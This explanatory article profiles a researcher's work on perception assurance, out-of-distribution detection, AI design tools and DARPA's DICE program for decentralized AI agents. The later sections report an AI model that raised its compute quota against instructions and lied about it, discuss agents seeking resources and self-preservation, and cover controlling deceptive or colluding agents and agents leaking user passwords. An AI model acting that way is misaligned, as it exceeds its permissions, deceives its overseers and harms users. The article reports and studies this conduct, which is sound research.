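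Predictive processing starts from the system's current model. The system uses the model to predict each sensor's next reading, then compares the prediction with the actual reading. A small difference leads to a small update. A large difference, which the paper calls a surprise, has three possible causes: a fault in a sensor or its interpretation, a flaw in the model, or an unexpected event in the world. Engineers have long used a similar method, the Kalman filter, for quantities such as position and speed. Predictive processing extends the idea to what an object is and what it is likely to do. It is also a well-known theory of human perception. Jha later built it into a system named TrinityAI.

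A slower, second level of software handles surprises and can draw on general knowledge. Suppose a car on a freeway is following a van with a bicycle painted on its rear doors. As the van gets closer, the detector changes its label from "van" to "bicycle". The model predicted a van, so the difference is large. The second level can apply the rule that bicycles are not allowed on the freeway and keep the label "van". It can also prevent surprises, for example by adding a "ghost" vehicle to the model where a truck blocks the view, so that the car avoids maneuvers that would be dangerous if something were there.

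The safety argument has two main branches. One has to show that small prediction errors mean the model is accurate enough, and the other that the system handles large errors safely. The first is the weak point, because the model's predictions can match the sensor readings when both are wrong. The paper gives the example of a system that cannot detect red cars. The sensors report no red cars, so the model neither contains nor predicts any, and the prediction error stays small until the collision.

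Developers therefore have to rule out such systematic faults in advance. The paper recommends comparing the system's model with a simulated world whose contents are known, over a few million simulated miles that include rain and fog. Proving a car safe by driving alone would take hundreds of millions to tens of billions of miles, according to a RAND study cited in the paper. Fewer miles should be enough here because systematic faults recur, whereas road tests also have to find very rare events. But a simulation can expose only faults that involve something it depicts, so assuring the world model depends largely on assuring the simulator. The argument also assumes that different kinds of sensors fail independently, but heavy snow, for example, can affect cameras and lidar at the same time.

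*Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* has no mathematics or case study, and its authors describe it as purely conceptual. DARPA's Assured Autonomy tools portal nevertheless lists it. A later paper on a similar two-level design, *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022), identifies this paper as the closest precedent and adds that ambiguity and novelty, as well as surprise, should trigger the slower level.

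### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Jha also worked, mainly with Anirban Roy of SRI, on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data a model was trained on. The model's answers to such inputs may be wrong but still confident. Most detectors compute a score that tends to be higher for unfamiliar inputs, and someone then has to choose the threshold for flagging an input. From 2022, Jha's papers used conformal methods, which turn any such score into a decision with a known rate of false alarms.

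*iDECODe* (2022), by Ramneet Kaur, Jha, Roy, Insup Lee and three others, scores how unfamiliar an input is to a network. Jha explains in the slides *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI* that the score comes from transforming the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, if a network draws a box around a car and the picture moves ten pixels to the left, the box should move by the same amount. The network has learned to behave this way on familiar inputs but may not on others, so a large discrepancy suggests an unfamiliar input. A 2023 successor, *CODiT*, applies the idea to video and other time series by dropping frames or changing their order.

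To convert a score into a decision, the user sets aside n familiar inputs that played no part in training and computes their scores. The conformal p-value of a new input with score s is

p = (1 + number of set-aside scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).

If two of 99 set-aside inputs score at least as high as the new one, p is 3/100, or 0.03. When the new input comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A detector that raises an alarm whenever p ≤ 0.05 therefore gives a false alarm on at most 5% of such inputs, however good or bad the scoring method is.

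Different scores detect different kinds of unfamiliar input, so it makes sense to use several. Akshayaa Magesh, Venugopal Veeravalli, Roy and Jha showed how in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing* (2023). Adding the scores, the obvious approach, can fail completely. Jha gives an example in which two independent scores both average 0 on familiar inputs, with a standard deviation of 1. On unfamiliar inputs, the first averages +1 and the second −1. The sum has the same distribution for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so no threshold on it can separate them.

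Magesh and her co-authors instead test each score separately, with its own conformal p-value, and raise an alarm if any test rejects the hypothesis that the input is familiar. Each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, so the individual thresholds have to be stricter. Five independent tests at 5% would give a false alarm on 23% of familiar inputs. The simplest remedy is to run each test at 1%, which keeps the overall rate to 5% or less even if the scores are related. This requires more set-aside data, because with n set-aside inputs p can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). A threshold of 1% needs at least 99 inputs, and an overall rate of 1% with five scores needs at least 499. These rates are averages over all the sets a user might have drawn, and a guarantee for one particular set takes even more data.

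The guarantee assumes that familiar inputs keep coming from the same source as the set-aside ones. If a camera ages or winter arrives, ordinary images may set off more alarms than the guarantee allows. Video is harder because successive frames resemble each other, so they are not independent samples.

The guarantee also does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs go undetected. For the two scores, separate tests with a combined false-alarm rate of 5% would catch only about 17% of the unfamiliar inputs, while a test on the sum would catch 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. If the averages moved to +4 and −4 instead, the separate tests would catch about 98% and the sum still only 5%. So detection depends on having at least one score that responds strongly to the kind of input that turns up, and nobody can be sure of that in advance. Jha reports experiments in which the combination detected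 more unfamiliar inputs than the alternatives across several datasets and network designs.

*Polysemantic Dropout*, which Jha and his collaborators released in September 2025, extended conformal detection to language models specialized for one field. Users can ask such a model about anything, so unfamiliar inputs are likely to be common.

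## From SRI technical director to DARPA program manager, 2022 to 2026

Jha next became technical director of SRI's Neuro-symbolic Computing and Intelligence (NuSCI) group. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and logical rules. Much of Jha's earlier work at SRI had looked for ways to detect when a network was wrong. The group also tried to build systems that made fewer mistakes, by giving them background knowledge to check a network's answers against.

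Two DARPA contracts brought SRI about $11 million for this work. The first was for trustworthy autonomous systems and was worth $5.4 million, according to SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*. The second was for AI that designs machines and was worth $5.63 million, according to SRI's *Neuro-symbolic Co-designer for Symbiotic Design of Cyber Physical Systems*. From 2023 to 2025 Jha also sat on DARPA's Information Science and Technology (ISAT) study group, which advises the agency on future computing research.

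### TrinityAI

DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) program, managed by Alvaro Velasquez, was motivated by the difficulty of fixing defects in neural networks. Engineers who find a defect can do little except retrain the network, and retraining may not remove the defect. A backup controller can keep the system safe, but if it takes over too often, the system never finishes its job. DARPA hypothesized that many of these defects arise because a network processes each input in isolation, without using what people already know about the world.

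IC News' *DARPA launches ANSR program* reported that the agency chose eight institutions to develop algorithms. SRI was one of four that would also work on assurance. DARPA planned to begin in computer games and end with a live exercise in which a machine would carry out a surveillance mission by itself. Jha led SRI's project, with partners at Carnegie Mellon, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the US Military Academy.

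The team named its system TrinityAI, for "Trustworthy, Resilient, and Interpretable AI". It builds on predictive processing and has three layers:

1. A neural layer recognizes individual things in the sensor data, such as a car or a person.
2. Large multimodal models, which work with both images and text, use the wider context to estimate where those things are going and what they are doing.
3. A logic program combines these estimates with written background knowledge and the goals of the mission to interpret the whole situation.

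The upper layers also send predictions back down, so the system can compare what a lower layer recognized with what the context suggests. Jha wants each layer to produce a set of probabilities rather than a single answer, because the distance between two sets of probabilities then measures how strongly the layers disagree. One of the distances he suggests is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

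One example in Jha's paper with Rushby and Shankar is a van with a bicycle painted on its rear doors. Suppose the neural layer assigns a probability of 0.9 to "bicycle" and 0.1 to "van". If the context layer assigns 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is only 0.04. If the context layer takes into account that the road is a freeway and assigns 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence is about 2.4. The large value is a warning that at least one layer is wrong, but it doesn't show which. If both layers make the same mistake, there is no warning.

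Jha reports a test in which part of each object was hidden. The baseline was ResNet, a standard image classifier.

| | Nothing hidden | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, all objects | 88.65% | 83.24% | 79.17% |
| TrinityAI, all objects | 95.51% | 94.70% | 93.13% |
| ResNet, bicycles | 57.24% | 12.52% | 2.36% |
| TrinityAI, bicycles | 66.25% | 66.66% | 31.36% |

TrinityAI lost little accuracy overall, but bicycles barely affected that figure because they made up only 1% of the objects, while cars made up 44%. With half of the object hidden, ResNet missed nearly all the bicycles and TrinityAI missed about two-thirds. The test also covered only accidental obstruction. SRI had listed resistance to deliberate manipulation, which is harder to achieve, as the first requirement for a trustworthy system.

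Anirban Roy led a related project to detect objects that do not belong in a scene because of their size, shape or surroundings. On one dataset, a neurosymbolic method that needed no training scored 90.82, compared with 73.29 for the group's earlier, specially trained network and 23.45 for a vision-language model alone. On a second dataset, the gain over the earlier network was much smaller, from 84.85 to 87.26. Jha also showed some of the failures and called the lack of quantitative reasoning "a key limitation" of the approach.

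The group also tried using a large model in place of a missing specification. Ravi Mangal, Corina Păsăreanu, Roy, Jha and others used CLIP, a model of roughly 500 million parameters that links images to words, to check a network of 11.7 million parameters. They tested whether the smaller network had learned relationships that people can describe, such as that a car is probably metallic and that something with a tail is probably not a car. Jha reasoned that small networks are more likely to pick up accidental correlations. This check is much weaker than Sherlock's proofs because CLIP can be wrong too, but it applies to properties that Sherlock cannot express.

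### AI that designs machines

The second contract was part of a DARPA program that aimed to take vehicles and weapons from first idea to deployment in months instead of years. The main obstacle for machine learning was a shortage of example designs, because companies keep theirs private. Adam Cobb, Jha and their colleagues therefore generated examples with software. Their dataset, AircraftVerse, contains designs for aerial vehicles, each with a CAD model, a structured description of its parts, including the batteries and propulsion, and results from engineering simulators. The group then used language models to build a generator that proposes new aircraft from performance requirements.

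In another experiment, a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error, designed ground vehicles for rough terrain. It switched from square and cylindrical wheels to mostly spherical ones, and added chassis segments to help the vehicles climb over obstacles.

Jha also took this line of work into business as a co-founder of P-1 AI, which is building an AI engineer named Archie. Its chief executive, Paul Eremenko, is a former chief technology officer of Airbus and United Technologies who earlier headed DARPA's Tactical Technology Office. Another co-founder, Sandeep Neema, is a former DARPA program manager. P-1 AI announced a $23 million seed round led by Radical Ventures in April 2025 and described its aim as "engineering AGI", a general intelligence for designing physical things.

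In a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*, Eremenko illustrated the problem with an engineer who might ask what happens if an Airbus A320's wing area grows by 10%. A model would ideally learn the answer from millions of aircraft designs, but there have been perhaps a thousand since the Wright brothers. P-1 AI takes the same approach as AircraftVerse, using physics to generate hypothetical designs. Many are close to designs that work, and a few are at the extremes so that the model learns why nobody builds those. Eremenko also mentioned Jha's 2011 doctorate on program synthesis. He said that once a physical design is written as a program, techniques for generating programs can generate designs.

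Eremenko expected to move to products about ten times more complex each year, from data-center cooling systems with around 1,000 different parts to aircraft with around a million. In July 2026 the company's customers were still in data-center cooling and power, and its first partnerships in cars and aerospace were due to start later that year. P-1 AI (2026) described Archie as working at the level of a junior mechanical and electrical engineer and changed the long-term aim to engineering "superintelligence". Eremenko had talked in 2025 about a set of tests for comparing Archie with human engineers, but the July announcement includes no scores. The company and its law firm, Goodwin (2026), also announced a $50 million Series A round led by New Enterprise Associates.

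Jha co-founded a second company, GearLabs, according to the biography published with the abstract of his May 2026 keynote, *The Cognitive Shift*. GearLabs is probably the SRI spinoff for manufacturing and supply networks that he mentioned a year earlier.

### His views on AI

Jha mentioned that spinoff in a talk at SRI's summer school on formal techniques. The slides are undated, but they refer to P-1 AI's seed round and still list him at SRI, so he probably gave the talk between April and August 2025. He listed four opinions about AI, ranging from "overhyped" to a revolution unlike anything before, and wrote that its impact "probably depends a lot on how we use it". He expected AI to matter most by amplifying human ingenuity and allowing much larger collaborations than are possible now.

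Jha asked whether there is a limit to how complex an idea one person can learn, and to how large a team can be and still work well. He compared the limit on team size to Amdahl's law in computing. If a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, extra processors can make the whole job at most ten times faster. Similarly, people on a large team spend time on coordination that adding members cannot reduce.

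He suggested that future teams would combine human experts with many AI agents. One slide plots the number of agents against the number of rounds they can talk without losing coherence. It marks fewer than 10 agents for 100 rounds and 1,000 agents for fewer than 10 rounds. It also marks 100,000 agents for 100 million rounds, apparently as the goal.

A year later, Jha spent much more of his time on the dangers. In *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, his slides for a May 2026 conference on high-confidence software, Jha (2026) wrote that AI agents going "rogue" is "expected". Almost any goal gives an agent reasons to acquire resources, keep itself running and protect the goal from change, so an agent with a harmless goal can still act against people's safety. Training data adds to the problem because it contains many descriptions of humans scheming. In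 one of Jha's examples, an OpenAI model was given a quota of 100 computing credits and told not to alter it. The model raised the quota to 500 and later lied about it. He lists "catastrophic failures" among the possible consequences of such scheming.

His remedy is a group of agents that keep one another in check, and he calls the choice between capability and control "a false dichotomy". This is more a hope than a finding, because agents can restrain one another only if they do not fail in the same way or collude. Moreover, in slides with the same title for prospective bidders later that month, Jha (2026) describes two "competing imperatives": keeping an agent to its role, and leaving it free enough to make new plans. He takes no position on regulating AI or pausing its development in either the 2025 talk or the 2026 slides.

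### DICE

Jha had joined DARPA's Information Innovation Office in August 2025, according to the agency's profile, although his personal page still listed SRI in January 2026. He designed the DICE program there, and its name is the title of both sets of slides. DARPA announced DICE on April 21, 2026, and accepted proposals from June 10 to August 25.

When several AI agents work together today, a central planner usually hands out the tasks and combines the results. DARPA's formal solicitation, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), argues that this arrangement is too slow and rigid for war. Every message has to pass through the planner, and an enemy who disables or corrupts it can disable the whole group. DICE is meant to let agents work together without a central planner.

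The solicitation describes an auction as one approach. An agent that receives a mission can pass it on, offer to do part of it and broadcast the rest, or take on all of it. Suppose the mission is to get supplies to earthquake survivors. One agent offers to survey the area and broadcasts what remains. A second offers to plan the routes, and a third takes the deliveries. If the second agent fails, the group re-auctions only the route planning.

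Software attached to each agent is meant to handle this coordination and keep the agent in its role by adjusting either the model's internal workings or the information and tools available to the model.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| Main aim | Working without a central planner | Withstanding attack | Scale |
| Agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
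| Messages between agents | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Failed or compromised agents | 20%, harmless failures | 20%, including deceptive agents | 33% |
| Steps an agent must stay in role | 1,000 | 1,000 under attack | 10,000 under attack |

The targets allow ten messages per agent in every phase. If each of 100,000 agents sent one message to every other, they would send about 10 billion messages, so agents will have to manage with very little contact. The last target for compromised agents is also demanding, because classical protocols for reaching agreement despite deceptive members work only if fewer than a third of the members are deceptive, unless messages carry unforgeable signatures.

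Jha points to Moltbook, a social network that attracted more than 100,000 AI agents in early 2026, as evidence that such groups need control. Some of the agents revealed their users' passwords for online services. He argues that any isolated group of agents will drift away from its purpose, but the Moltbook data are a poor test of that claim. More than half of the posts received no response, and one analysis he cites classed only 15% of the active agents as autonomous and 55% as under human influence.

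DARPA promises that the agents will stay under human control. According to its *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2026), a person assigns the mission and the agents then work "without continuous human intervention". Control therefore depends mostly on limits that engineers build in beforehand. DARPA expects statistical guarantees, rather than proof, that agents will stay within those limits. In a group of 100,000, a guarantee that holds for 99.9% of agents still leaves 100 that may not comply.

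Published criticism specifically of DICE is hard to find. The Debrief's *DARPA Wants to Build an Army of 100,000 AI Agents* comes closest. It notes that DARPA wants some unforeseen behavior, since an enemy can also predict a scripted system, and leaves open whether that is compatible with control. DARPA's main reassurance is on its *DICE* program page, which rules out developing or deploying autonomous systems in the real world. All tests will take place in simulation, and DARPA will not pay for robots.

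That limits the experiments more than the eventual use of the results. According to the solicitation, the ultimate aim is to make decisions faster than an enemy in future operations, and the schedule ends with demonstrations of readiness for transition. Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026) reported that DICE may supply ideas to the Pentagon's lead office for drone warfare, whose budget would rise from $226 million to $54 billion under the 2027 spending proposal. DARPA also expects the teams to publish most of their research and code, so other countries and companies could use it too.

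The agency has not disclosed the program's budget and does not appear to have named the winning teams yet. Under Jha's schedule, the program starts in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, so the first phase will probably end in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. In that phase, the teams have to outperform systems with a central planner.
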